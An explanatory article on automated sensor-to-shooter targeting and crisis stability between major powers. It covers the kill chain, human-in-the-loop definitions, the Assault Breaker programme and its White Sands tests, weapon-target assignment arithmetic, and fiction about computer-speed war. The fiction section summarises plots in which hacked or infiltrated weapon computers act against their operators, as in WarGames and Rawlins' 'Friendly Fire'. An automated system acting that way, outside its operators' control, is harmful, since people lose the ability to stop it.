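# Automated Battlefield Targeting in Seconds and Crisis Stability Between Major Powers

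## What are sensor-to-shooter systems and crisis stability?

A sensor-to-shooter system is a military network that connects sensors, such as radars and cameras, to weapons, such as missiles and guns. A command computer usually works out which weapon should fire at which target. Armies build these networks mainly to hit moving targets. A truck carrying a missile launcher may stay in one place for only a few minutes, so a strike that takes an hour to arrange would arrive too late. The United States began work on the problem in the 1970s with the Assault Breaker programme, and the Pentagon's present targeting software, the Maven Smart System, has much the same purpose.

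Crisis stability is an idea from nuclear strategy. A crisis is stable when neither side gains by attacking first or in haste. Some worry that sensor-to-shooter systems make crises less stable, because if one army can destroy another's launchers within minutes of spotting them, each government may fear that it will lose its forces before it can use them if it waits. Others expect these systems to make crises more stable, because a government that foresees losing its tanks on the first morning of an invasion may decide not to invade.

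### One vehicle in the kill chain

The US Air Force picks many of its targets days ahead. Staff officers usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing an air tasking order, which then governs about 24 hours of flying. That is fast enough for fixed targets such as bridges and airfields, but a vehicle that turns up after the staff have issued the order needs a quicker procedure. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out one with six steps, which airmen call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The wording grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force Chief of Staff, who predicted that early in the 21st century the Air Force would be able to locate and target anything that moved, anywhere on Earth. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

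For example, an enemy truck carrying a missile launcher might leave a wood at night and turn onto a road, where a distant radar aircraft detects its movement. This is the find step, and it establishes only that something is moving in an area commanders had told the crew to watch. In the fix step, analysts turn more sensors on the truck to locate it exactly and identify it. They try to determine whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle it is, and then, if they can, what it is about to do. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed. In the track step, someone has to keep following the truck. If it passes under a bridge and the radar loses it, the crew returns to the fix step, or perhaps to the find step.

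The target step can take the longest. Officers decide what effect they want on the truck and choose a weapon. They check the rules of engagement, the list of places they may not strike, the likely harm to civilians and the position of friendly troops, and they obtain approval. In the engage step, they confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who fires. To assess the result, the crew points its sensors at the road again. If the truck is still moving, the staff may recommend a second attack.

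Each piece of equipment has a fairly distinct role in this work. Sensors detect targets and, after the strike, provide a picture of the damage. The command computer merges different sensors' reports of the same target into a single track, so that one truck detected by two radars appears only once on the screen. It also calculates which weapons should go to which targets, a step called weapon-target assignment. This is trivial with one truck and one launcher but a serious mathematical problem with sixty trucks and forty missiles. The launcher receives the target's coordinates over a data link, passes them to the missile and fires.

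Faster computers are only one way to shorten the chain. The U.S. Air Force recommends running steps at the same time instead of one after another, and an armed drone can combine several steps by spotting the truck itself. The Air Force also says reaction time drops a great deal when commanders settle their objectives, priorities and limits before any target appears, so much of what looks like machine speed comes from human judgment exercised in advance. In the same doctrine, it warns that planners in a hurry have less time to keep friendly units out of the way and may send an aircraft carrying the wrong munition.

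### Where a person can approve or veto

For planned missions, the weapon's operator normally has the authority to attack. For a target like the truck, commanders are supposed to delegate that authority to whichever command post has the best information, though for some sensitive targets only someone senior to the joint force commander can approve the attack. People can stop the attack at several points. A commander may have ruled out that type of vehicle in advance, an analyst may reject the identification, the approving officer may refuse, or the operator may hold fire. With many weapons, no one can stop the attack after launch.

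The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe how much of the process a machine has taken over. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, while with a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) defines the first term more broadly, to include any weapon that engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile qualifies, even though nobody steers it after launch, and one approval could presumably cover a whole column of trucks. For on-the-loop weapons, under the 2024 *Defense Primer*, operators must be able to monitor and halt an engagement.

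A supervisor's power to halt an automated weapon is useful only if there is time to use it. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun that US warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. The ship could be destroyed if the gun had to wait for a sailor to approve each shot, so the crew can set the gun to find and engage missiles automatically. Leys argues that once such exchanges happen faster than humans can react, the supervisor becomes irrelevant at best and dangerous at worst.

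The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology, described the same difficulty in its 1985 study *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*. A defence designed to destroy missiles while their engines were still burning would have three to five minutes to detect the launch, confirm an attack, decide to respond and allocate its weapons. Requiring human approval would use up much of that time. The OTA considered a compromise that would require human approval on ordinary days and let the system fire by itself during a crisis. It observed that this would increase the incentive for surprise attack, because an attacker who struck on an ordinary day would face the slower defence. When to require human approval is therefore a question of stability as well as of law or ethics.

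Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, has objected to the loop categories because they draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. Leys explains that this collaboration can change during a single mission. Officials still use the terms. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV) that the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April and now envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing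 the present. The *Defense Primer* of March 2026 makes clear that US policy does not forbid a weapon with no human in or on the loop.

### Three clocks

Claims that some system works "in seconds" often run together three different measurements:

- Sensor-to-shooter time runs from a sensor's detection of a target to the firing of a weapon at it.
- Missile flight time runs from the firing to the impact.
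- Decision time is what a person or government has between learning of a threat and having to act.

A rough calculation shows how the first two differ. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 11 metres every second. Suppose the launcher is 150 kilometres away and the missile averages one kilometre a second, so its flight takes 150 seconds. If the network needs ten minutes to fire, the truck will be up to 8.3 kilometres from where the radar first detected it when the missile lands. If the network needs ten seconds, the distance falls to about 1.8 kilometres. Getting from ten seconds down to one saves only another 100 metres, because nearly all the remaining delay is the missile's flight time. To reduce the distance much further, the army needs a closer launcher, a faster missile, or one that can correct its aim on the way.

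Political decision time is different from sensor-to-shooter time, and no test range can measure it. A government with a ten-second kill chain could still deliberate for a month before authorising the first shot. But one side's short sensor-to-shooter time can reduce the other side's decision time, even before anyone has fired. Leaders whose missile trucks could be destroyed within minutes of discovery may feel that they have to disperse them, or use them, while they still can.

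### Crisis stability

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) takes its definition of crisis stability from a 1985 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment. Crisis stability is a measure of how far "strategic force characteristics might, in a crisis situation, reduce incentives to initiate" nuclear war. A weapon is destabilising if it gives leaders in a crisis significant reasons to start a nuclear war, and particularly "to attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". Because the definition includes this pressure to act quickly, strategists use the concept when they argue about fast weapons.

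The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that a leader is more tempted to strike first when war seems more likely and when striking first has a larger advantage over striking second. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose peace scores 0, a war in which the enemy strikes first scores −100, and a war in which the leader's own side strikes first scores −80. If the leader estimates the chance that the enemy is about to attack as *p*, waiting scores −100*p* on average, so striking first is better only if *p* is above 0.8. If new weapons would let a first strike destroy most of the enemy's launchers, raising its score to −40, the threshold falls to 0.4. If striking first and striking second score the same, the leader gains nothing by striking first, even if an enemy attack is certain.

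The danger grows because the opponent is making the same calculation. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), the economist Thomas Schelling recalls how American strategists came to recognize this in the late 1950s. A surprise attack would appeal to an enemy that thought it could hit the other side's bombers and missiles before they launched, especially if it feared that those forces were about to attack.

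Their remedy was second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. For the OTA, this meant that the weapons and their chain of command had to survive the attack, and that the weapons then had to be able to reach their targets. Missile submarines at sea did well by this standard, and missiles in fixed silos did less well. It also follows that each side should want the other to have this capability. By Schelling's account, when senators asked Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, why he was pleased that the Soviet Union was building forces the United States could not destroy, he answered that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they believed they were vulnerable.

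A government that doubts its nuclear missiles would survive an attack could instead launch them after sensors report the attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This is called launch on warning, though US documents often say "launch under attack". Altmann and Sauer put the interval before the warheads land at 10 to 30 minutes. The OTA distinguished this from "launch after attack". In its example, Soviet submarine missiles hit American bomber bases first, and the United States fires its silo missiles after those explosions but before the slower Soviet missiles reach the silos. Leaders would then know that the attack was real, whereas under launch on warning they would have only sensor reports to rely on.

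Gerson, in his chapter of the same volume, finds no universally accepted definition of strategic stability, the broader concept that includes crisis stability, and no agreed way to measure it. The OTA treated crisis stability as a matter of degree and as only one influence on a leader, alongside doctrine, temperament and the course of the crisis. Crisis stability also applies to conventional forces, because tanks and missile trucks, like missile silos, can give an advantage to the side that moves first. Altmann and Sauer point to the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, whose signatories wanted to remove the capability for surprise attack on the continent.

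### Three ways a conflict can grow

In deliberate escalation, a government chooses to widen or intensify a conflict. The OTA thought Soviet leaders might choose a limited nuclear attack if they faced defeat in a vital non-nuclear war.

Inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate act that has an unintended effect on the opponent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how a navy might track enemy submarines for sound tactical reasons and make the enemy doubt that its nuclear missile submarines would survive. If the enemy then readied its remaining nuclear forces to fire, the navy would have provoked a nuclear alert it did not intend.

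Accidental escalation starts from something that no one in authority chose, such as a malfunction or a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack that did not exist. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a machine error and reported a malfunction, so nothing escalated. If his superiors had believed the warning and fired, their choice would have blurred the line between accidental escalation and the other kinds. It still makes sense to call such a war accidental, because a machine fault would have set it off.

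Speed could affect all three, but not necessarily equally or always in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that leaders who expect to lose a conventional war too fast to think may adopt launch on warning or give subordinates launch authority in advance. It also argues that states confident in their second-strike forces have much less reason to take such risks. A ten-second kill chain might therefore be nearly harmless between one pair of rivals and very dangerous between another. The question is under what conditions a faster kill chain shortens the time leaders have to choose between war and restraint.

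## How do an airborne radar and a central computer direct a missile salvo?

In the 1970s NATO planners expected a Soviet invasion of West Germany to come in waves. The first wave would try to break through the front at a few points, and fresh tank forces would then drive through the gaps. NATO wanted to hit those later waves before they reached the front. At the time only crewed aircraft flying deep into enemy territory could do that without nuclear weapons, according to *Decisions To Be Made in Charting Future of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

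The Defense Science Board looked for an alternative in 1976. It concluded that the main parts already existed or soon could: radars that pick out moving vehicles, missiles with enough range, and small munitions that home in on tanks. In 1978 the Pentagon gave DARPA, its agency for high-risk research, the job of making them work together, under the name Assault Breaker. Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman (1991) say in *DARPA Technical Accomplishments* that people had discussed the idea for years, but nobody had put the parts together and tried them before. They wrote their history under contract to DARPA, though they are fairly frank about what went wrong.

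### From the radar to the tank

The radar, Pave Mover, flew in the weapons bay of an F-111 strike aircraft, which would stay on NATO's side of the front. Its main mode relied on the Doppler effect. A vehicle moving towards or away from the radar returns an echo at a slightly different frequency from the ground underneath it, so it stands out. A parked tank doesn't stand out, and one driving straight across the beam hardly does. For parked vehicles the radar had a second mode, synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along the aircraft's flight path into a sharp picture of a small area. This needed far more computation, so it only supplemented the first mode. Kopp (1984) puts the radar's range at well over 100 kilometres in *Precision Guided Munitions*, an aviation magazine article.

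The aircraft did little processing. It sent raw radar data to a van on the ground, where computers turned the echoes into tracks and drew them on a map. The original plan was to combine these tracks with reports from many other sensors. A companion project, BETA, was supposed to narrow several hundred thousand battlefield objects down to a few thousand that might be worth attacking. But BETA and Assault Breaker had such tight schedules that DARPA never connected them, and Assault Breaker went ahead with its own ground station.

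A commander watching the display decided whether to strike. To strike, according to Kopp, the commander switched the radar into an attack mode that could follow six clusters of vehicles at once, together with the missiles flying towards them. The ground station gave each missile a target location, and ground launchers fired the missiles. For the first part of the flight, each missile used inertial guidance, estimating its position from its own measurements of its movement since launch.

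Near the target, the missile opened and released its submunitions, the small weapons that attacked the tanks. DARPA tried two kinds. The first was the terminally guided submunition, or TGSM, a small unpowered glider with an infrared seeker. It came down nose first under a parachute and began searching in a spiral at about 900 metres. If it found nothing, it searched again lower down. Once it detected a tank, it dropped the parachute and dived onto the roof, where the armour is thin. The seeker compared two infrared bands to distinguish tanks from flares and fires.

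The second kind, the Skeet, was a squat cylinder less than ten centimetres across. A carrier threw it out spinning, with a deliberate wobble that swept its fixed infrared sensor over the ground. When the sensor detected something that looked like a tank, the Skeet fired a metal slug down at it. Kopp expected the production missile to carry either 12 TGSMs or 48 Skeets.

A person chose which column to attack, and the submunition then selected a tank within it. This still counts as having a human in the loop under the Congressional Research Service's broad definition.

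### Why the missile needs corrections in flight

A vehicle travelling at 20 km/h moves about 6.7 kilometres if the network takes 20 minutes to turn a radar echo into a launch, and about 110 metres if the network takes 20 seconds. In the 1980s, NATO's delay was probably much closer to 20 minutes than to 20 seconds. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in *New Technology for NATO* (1987) that the alliance's sensors fell far short of supplying targeting data on highly mobile targets "without undue delays".

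The vehicle also keeps moving while the missile is in flight. A missile travelling 100 kilometres at one kilometre a second takes 100 seconds to arrive, and in that time the vehicle covers another 560 metres. The computer can allow for this by aiming ahead of the column, but the aim point will be wrong if the column changes speed, stops at a bridge or turns off at a junction. The missile's estimate of its own position will also have drifted during the flight.

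How much this matters depends on how much ground the submunitions can search, and the sources give different figures. In *Transformation and Transition*, a second history written for DARPA (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a chapter by Jasper Lupo has each submunition searching a circle 75 metres across. Another chapter describes TGSMs of the period scanning a strip 500 to 1,000 metres wide and perhaps several kilometres long. With the smaller area, one unexpected stop could be enough to lose the target. The larger area would allow for much more error, though a strip that wide could still miss a column that had driven for 20 minutes in an unknown direction.

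Assault Breaker used its airborne radar, Pave Mover, to steer the missile. The radar pointed its beam where the missile was expected to appear. A transponder on the missile replied, and the ground station then tracked the missile and the column of tanks together. Because the same radar measured both, a 100-metre error in the aircraft's estimate of its own position shifted the missile and the tanks by the same 100 metres, and the measured distance between them stayed correct.

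The station then sent corrections to the missile by adding data to the radar's pulses. According to Kopp, the data consisted of the missile's position, the position and velocity of the column's centre, the direction in which the column was strung out, and the pattern in which to release the submunitions. The missile adjusted its course towards what the engineers called the basket, the region of air and interval of time within which it had to release the submunitions. The engineers had calculated the basket's dimensions by working backwards from what the submunitions could find on their own.

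The system was hard to program, partly because the radar measured positions relative to a moving aircraft while the missile's guidance measured them relative to the ground, so the software had to keep converting between the two. In the 1991 history, Van Atta and colleagues blame problems like this for a delay of about a year.

### The tests at White Sands

DARPA began by testing the parts separately, usually with two contractors competing on each. Helicopters carried the seekers over tanks to test whether they could tell a tank from warm ground, and both the TGSM and the Skeet passed. Two missiles, one derived from the Patriot air defence missile and the other from the Lance artillery missile, reached the required accuracy. Kopp reports that when some of the Patriot-derived missiles went off course because of star tracker problems, Pave Mover located them and steered them back. If he is right,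 this is good evidence that the correction link worked, though he doesn't say how many missiles were involved.

The last phase tested the radar, missile and submunitions together against real tanks at White Sands Missile Range in late 1982. Several of these final tests failed. In the last one, five TGSMs hit five tanks, one each. The Skeets hit nothing in the final tests. The tanks were stationary, and a radar on the ground stood in for Pave Mover.

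In 1981 the Pentagon told the Senate that the final shots would test the whole system against moving targets. But according to the 1991 history, the tests left out some of the intended features, partly because there wasn't enough money.

The accounts also conflict on some basic points. In one chapter of the 2003 history by Van Atta and colleagues, aircraft dropped the five successful submunitions, but in Lupo's chapter a missile released them. A missile seems more likely, since this phase was meant to test the components together. Kopp describes the Skeet as a success, which is hard to reconcile with its hitting nothing in the final series. He may have meant the earlier component tests.

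Five hits out of five is too small a sample to be conclusive. Submunitions that hit only 55% of the time would still score five out of five about once in every 20 attempts, and this was the best result of a series that included several failures. The spread of the hits is more impressive. If five submunitions each hit one of five tanks at random, they would cover all five only about 4% of the time. So the release pattern probably gave each submunition its own tank, at least for a layout of parked tanks the testers had arranged.

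The White Sands tests showed that a homing submunition could find and hit a tank from above, and that the components could work together at least once. They didn't show that the system could find a moving column by airborne radar, guide a missile to it and destroy the vehicles in one continuous sequence. They are also poor evidence about speed, because a 20-minute delay makes no difference when the tanks are parked.

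General Donald Keith, who ran Army research and development, told Congress that the guided submunitions were only at the technology demonstration stage and that nobody had yet made the sensor and warhead small enough to fit inside a missile. In 1981 GAO had listed three things the Pentagon still needed to do: prove that the concept was feasible, compare its cost with that of other weapons, and find a way for the Army and Air Force to run it jointly. The tests helped with feasibility, but the other two tasks remained.

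### What became of it

Pave Mover became JSTARS, the Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System. In 1984 the Army and Air Force agreed that the Air Force would fly the radar and the Army would build a ground-launched missile. The Air Force eventually settled on converted Boeing 707s. The Army's missile became the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS), a descendant of the Lance-derived missile in the 1982 tests. The new radar did have to handle moving vehicles. *ESD Tunes Up For a Tactical Push*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes plans to test it against anything from a few trucks to large numbers of tanks spread over a wide area.

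The United States used both systems against Iraq in 1991. Two JSTARS aircraft, still in development, flew 49 combat sorties. During the battle for the Saudi town of Khafji, they detected about 80 Iraqi vehicles heading to join the fighting, and other aircraft attacked and stopped the column. They also tracked the Iraqi retreat from Kuwait City and passed the information to commanders, who sent more aircraft. The Army fired 32 ATACMS missiles at air defence and supply sites, artillery and rocket positions, and bridges.

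The radar found moving vehicles for aircraft to attack, and the missiles were fired mostly at targets that stayed in place for a while. Nobody had joined the two as Assault Breaker was meant to. ATACMS carried bomblets for use against people and unarmoured equipment, and as late as 2003 JSTARS still could not send course corrections to a missile in flight. Earlier, West German officials had thought ballistic missiles such as ATACMS were mainly suited to stationary, soft targets, according to *European Views on FOFA*, a chapter of the same Office of Technology Assessment study.

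The Army did develop a version of ATACMS to kill moving tanks. It carried 13 submunitions called BAT, which detected vehicles by sound and then homed in on their heat. The Army received a limited number from 2002 and cancelled the programme in 2003. DARPA's *Assault Breaker*, a page on the agency's website, overstates this record by listing BAT among the descendants that were "ultimately fielded with high success". The Skeet was more successful than its results at White Sands would suggest. It became part of an Air Force cluster bomb, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, and Kopp records in a note added in 2005 that American aircraft used the bomb against Iraqi armour in 2003.

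Technical problems, especially with the submunitions, explain some of this, but the 2003 history gives at least as much weight to the interests of the Army and the Air Force. The Army would have had to rely on an Air Force radar to aim its missiles. The Air Force would have had to spend flying hours finding targets for the Army that it could have attacked itself. The Army also wanted to buy tanks first, and the Air Force wanted to buy fighters. NATO still included deep strikes on follow-on forces in its plans, partly because of the 1982 results.

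### Which missile goes to which target

With several columns on the screen and a limited number of missiles, weapon-target assignment becomes a real problem. Software now proposes pairings of weapons and targets in exercises like the US Army's Project Convergence. The usual formulation gives each target a value and each missile a probability of destroying each target. The computer then looks for the assignment that leaves the least value standing:

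$$\min \sum_j V_j \prod_i (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that missile $i$ destroys target $j$ if fired at it. The variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if missile $i$ goes to target $j$ and 0 otherwise, and each missile can go to only one target. The product is the probability that a target survives every missile sent at it, assuming the missiles succeed or fail independently.

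Suppose there are three identical missiles and two targets. Target A has a value of 10, and each missile has a 0.5 chance of destroying it. Target B has a value of 6 and a kill probability of 0.7. There are only four ways to use all the missiles:

| Missiles on A | Missiles on B | Expected value left at A | Expected value left at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.25 | 6.00 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.80 | **4.30** |
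| 1 | 2 | 5.00 | 0.54 | 5.54 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 | 0.16 | 10.16 |

The best choice is two missiles on A and one on B. The computer could also find this by assigning missiles one at a time, each to the target where it removes the most value. The first missile removes 5 at A or 4.2 at B, so it goes to A. The second removes 2.5 at A or 4.2 at B, so it goes to B. The third removes 2.5 at A or 1.26 at B, so it goes to A.

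This shortcut always works when the missiles are identical but can fail badly when they differ. Say two targets are worth 10 each. The first missile can destroy A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.8, while the second can reach only A, with probability 0.8. The shortcut sends the first missile to A, which leaves nothing that can hit B, and the expected surviving value is 10.2. Sending the first missile to B and the second to A reduces that to 4. Checking every possible assignment would avoid the mistake, but with 40 different missiles and 60 trucks, the number of assignments has 72 digits. Practical systems therefore have to use more efficient search methods or stop at an answer that is good enough.

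The formula also assumes that all the missiles leave together. Suppose the commander instead fires one missile at A and one at B, checks the results, and then fires the third at the more valuable survivor. The expected surviving value falls from 4.3 to 3.67, and 35% of the time the first two missiles destroy both targets and the third isn't fired. But waiting takes at least one missile flight plus the time needed to check the damage, and by then a surviving target may have driven off. An army that expects its targets, or its own launchers, to disappear within minutes will be inclined to fire everything at once.

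The calculation leaves out several important things, including the chance that the target has been misidentified. Reducing A's value in proportion to the doubt changes little. If analysts are only 51% sure that A is a military column, its value falls from 10 to 5.1, and the best plan is still to fire two missiles at it. This adjustment counts a strike on the wrong vehicles as only a wasted missile. If A might be a column of refugees, someone has to assign a large negative value to hitting them, and no radar can measure what that value should be. The same is true for civilians who live next to a correctly identified target.

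The political meaning of a target is even harder to put into a number. An enemy headquarters might score higher than any tank column, yet the officers inside may be the people who would have to pass on an order to cease fire. The choice of weapon can also have political meaning, but in the formula a ballistic missile differs from other weapons only in its kill probability. The Lance missile, from which ATACMS descends, could carry a nuclear warhead. According to the 1991 history, West German officials repeatedly objected to plans for firing ballistic missiles deep into the Soviet rear because they feared this might start a tactical nuclear war on German territory.

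## How has fiction pictured wars fought at computer speed?

In 1960, eighteen years before DARPA started Assault Breaker, *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a short story about a computer that picks a weapon for each incoming target, launches it and corrects its course by radio. Many later stories and films have pictured similar wars, but they differ on how much the machine decides, how long people have to think and where control fails. Some came much closer to the real systems than others.

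### Thirty seconds at the radar screen

*Pushbutton War* (Martino, 1960) is set at an Arctic base that guards the United States against missiles coming over the Pole. A Launch Control Officer watches a radar screen on which computers mark each object's speed, path and probable point of impact. He alone judges whether an object is a missile. If he misses one, the country loses a city, but if he launches at too many false targets, he runs out of interceptors, and no more will normally arrive before spring.

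Martino calculates how long the officer has to decide. The curve of the Earth hides a low missile from the radar until it reaches 83° north on the far side of the Pole. An interceptor needs 385 seconds to reach it, so the officer must launch by the time the missile passes 85°. The missile covers a degree of latitude in 14 seconds, which gives him 28 seconds, and Martino rounds this to "at most thirty". With three missiles on the screen, he would have less than ten seconds for each. Real defences face the same limit, because decision time is the warning time minus the time the interceptor needs to reach its target. Each extra degree of radar coverage would give the officer another 14 seconds, and a satellite that detected the missile's launch would give him several minutes.

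When an attack comes, he presses a red button and orders his assistants to launch one interceptor at each hostile track. A computer then selects the interceptor, times the launch and steers the climb, much as the Assault Breaker ground station would later steer its missiles. Then the interceptor's human pilot takes over. The enemy missile has blown itself into more than two dozen fragments, one of which is a hydrogen bomb, and the pilot has 183 seconds to find the bomb. He compares temperatures and radar echoes, loses 75 seconds to a jammer, and fires with less than twelve seconds left.

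The machinery works perfectly in this attack. The near-disaster happened a week earlier, when another station launched an interceptor at an unannounced satellite, and the pilot recognised it and held his fire. Martino's system therefore has one person who launches the interceptor and another who shoots, and the second can correct the first. Martino expected interceptors to have pilots, but America's present interceptors against long-range missiles are uncrewed, so no pilot can make that second check.

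### Machines that retaliate by themselves

The computer in Bova's *The Next Logical Step* (1962) only simulates wars, but in such detail that anyone who puts on a helmet can watch the fighting. A CIA man sits through a standard war game, which begins when a patrol plane finds enemy submarines in the Gulf of Mexico. Six submarines fire, and the first missile sets off whole fleets of missiles and bombers. Some secret missiles launch automatically because a command post has stopped sending the radio signal that held them back. The missile war lasts six days. The armies then fight on with rifles and bayonets, and most of the people who survive the fighting starve.

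The CIA man learns that this was an average plan and that some are worse. Eight senior officers have resigned or gone mad after one session. The general who runs the machine wants the enemy to steal its design so that enemy generals will see the same thing. Like Robert McNamara with the Soviet missiles, he expects his own side to be safer if the other side's calculations change. But the general's plan in Bova's story works only if the simulation is right and the enemy believes it. A government that suspected a trick, or whose own computer predicted a victory with few losses, might not be deterred.

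In *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 satirical film, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will destroy all human life if American nuclear forces attack. The Nation's *The Pentagon's Next Project* recounts how deranged US Air Force officers, trying to provoke a war, set off the machine. It is designed to leave leaders no time to reconsider after an attack, but human control has already failed by then, because an officer sent the bombers without the president's consent. The Americans also learn about the machine only after the bombers have set out, too late for it to deter anyone. The real Soviet Union later built a semi-automatic retaliatory system, Perimeter.

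In *WarGames* (1983), the machine is in the United States. A teenage hacker breaks into WOPR, a supercomputer at the headquarters of the North American air defence command, and starts what he thinks is a game called World War III. The computer treats the game as a real war and prepares to retaliate. The Nation writes that it launches, but in the film it comes close and then stops.

The same article praises the film for accurately showing a nuclear command system that was, and still is, highly automated. That's fair for the warning and communications equipment, but the film is wrong about who can launch. In the United States the president alone, not a computer, makes the final decision, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *What 'A House of Dynamite' Gets Right and Wrong* (2025), a guide to a more recent film. The more realistic danger in *WarGames* is that officers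 may see an attack on their screens that isn't happening, as Stanislav Petrov did at a Soviet warning centre in the year the film came out.

### What Reagan asked, and what he got

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on the weekend of its release, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. At a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen on 8 June 1983, he asked whether anyone had seen it. Nobody had, so he told them the plot in detail, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers.

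Vessey came back a week later and, according to Kaplan (2016), told the president that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and fifteen months after the question Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications and government computer systems.

The link between film and directive is unusually direct, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one reporter. New America and MEL Magazine both take the story from Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, so they don't corroborate it. The effect was also narrower than some retellings suggest. Reagan asked about hackers, and the resulting directive dealt with computer security. It did not change who could order a nuclear launch or how long that person had to decide, though MEL Magazine's subheading jokingly thanks the film's star for "the lack of accidental nuclear wars". Vessey's answer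 suggests that specialists already understood the problem and that the film mainly prompted the president to ask about it.

Novelists of the period wrote about the war for which DARPA had designed Assault Breaker. General Sir John Hackett, who had commanded NATO's Northern Army Group, published *The Third World War* in 1978 and a second version in 1982. Tom Clancy and Larry Bond followed in 1986 with *Red Storm Rising*, in which NATO and the Warsaw Pact fight with only conventional weapons. Hackett mainly worried about whether NATO had enough forces ready. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *World War III; A novel warning*, that he had asked people in Europe and the United States what minimum improvements would let the alliance survive an initial assault. NATO lost in his first manuscript, which disturbed the alliance officials who saw it, according to Reason's *The Empire Disintegrates*.

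These books reached powerful readers. The British prime minister James Callaghan gave Hackett's novel to President Carter. According to War Room, a journal of the US Army War College, the novel sold three million copies and Reagan talked about how much it had influenced his thinking. Reagan also recommended *Red Storm Rising* to Margaret Thatcher, according to Forces News. But what a president reads is weak evidence about policy, and no directive followed these books comparable to the one that followed *WarGames*.

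### Weapons that change sides

*Moths to the Flame*, Rawlins's 1990s book about computers, includes a war story and a forecast. The story, *Friendly Fire*, takes place on an orbiting platform armed with X-ray lasers. Its commander sees enemy missiles rising and presses the button to shoot them down. When nothing happens, he checks the instructions and tries again. Then another platform in his own battalion fires on him. The enemy had spent its money on software that infiltrated his country's weapons, and it now controls them as well as its own.

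The commander is a human in the loop, but his order has no effect. More time wouldn't help, because he lost control before the war began. Rawlins adds that, as far as the commander knows at first, the attack could be an unusually realistic exercise. If a government seriously suspected this kind of sabotage, it could no longer be confident in its second-strike capability, however well its missiles were protected against explosions.

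The forecast *Shell-Shocked by Dr. Strangelove* starts from the machine gun. With a single-shot gun, a person went through a long process before each brief mechanical action. By 1870, one press of a trigger could release more than a hundred bullets a minute, and the shooter controlled much less of what followed. Rawlins expects the same to happen to whole battles, because each commander has to see, decide and act before the enemy does. In "one extreme version" of war thirty to fifty years ahead, people decide only whether to begin, and the machines then fight until they have destroyed one side.

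Rawlins supports the argument about speed with a real case. In *The Bloody Crystal*, another chapter of the book, he describes an Argentine aircraft firing an Exocet missile at the British destroyer HMS *Sheffield* in 1982. The missile flew for almost three minutes, but the crew had only fifteen seconds' warning. Such short warning is a good reason to have a gun like the Phalanx, but a much weaker reason to automate a whole war. The extreme forecast also leaves out any decision to stop. Leaders may want to end a war a day after starting it, and whether their machines can receive that order depends on how the machines are designed as well as how fast they fight.

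### A House of Dynamite and the Pentagon's memo

In Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025), people rather than computers remain in control, but they have only about 18 minutes to respond to a single missile heading for Chicago from somewhere in the Pacific. Two American interceptors fail to stop it, and officials have to advise the president without knowing who fired it. Back from the Brink, a campaign against nuclear weapons, calls the 18-minute timeline plausible, since a Russian land-based missile would take 25 to 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine offshore would take 10 to 15 minutes, or less.

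The uncertainty about who attacked is less likely, because American satellites would probably identify the country responsible quickly, according to Just Security. The film hints, however, that an attack may have disabled the satellites. If so, the president's problem starts with a sensor, as it does for Martino's officer.

Near the end of the film, an adviser tells the president that his choices are "surrender or suicide", and the film stops before he gives an order, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objects that he would have more time. A president would face pressure to use nuclear forces before losing them only in a massive attack on those forces, and one missile aimed at Chicago leaves almost all of them intact. The interceptors and anyone trying to leave the city have only 18 minutes, but the president could order retaliation the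 next day or not at all.

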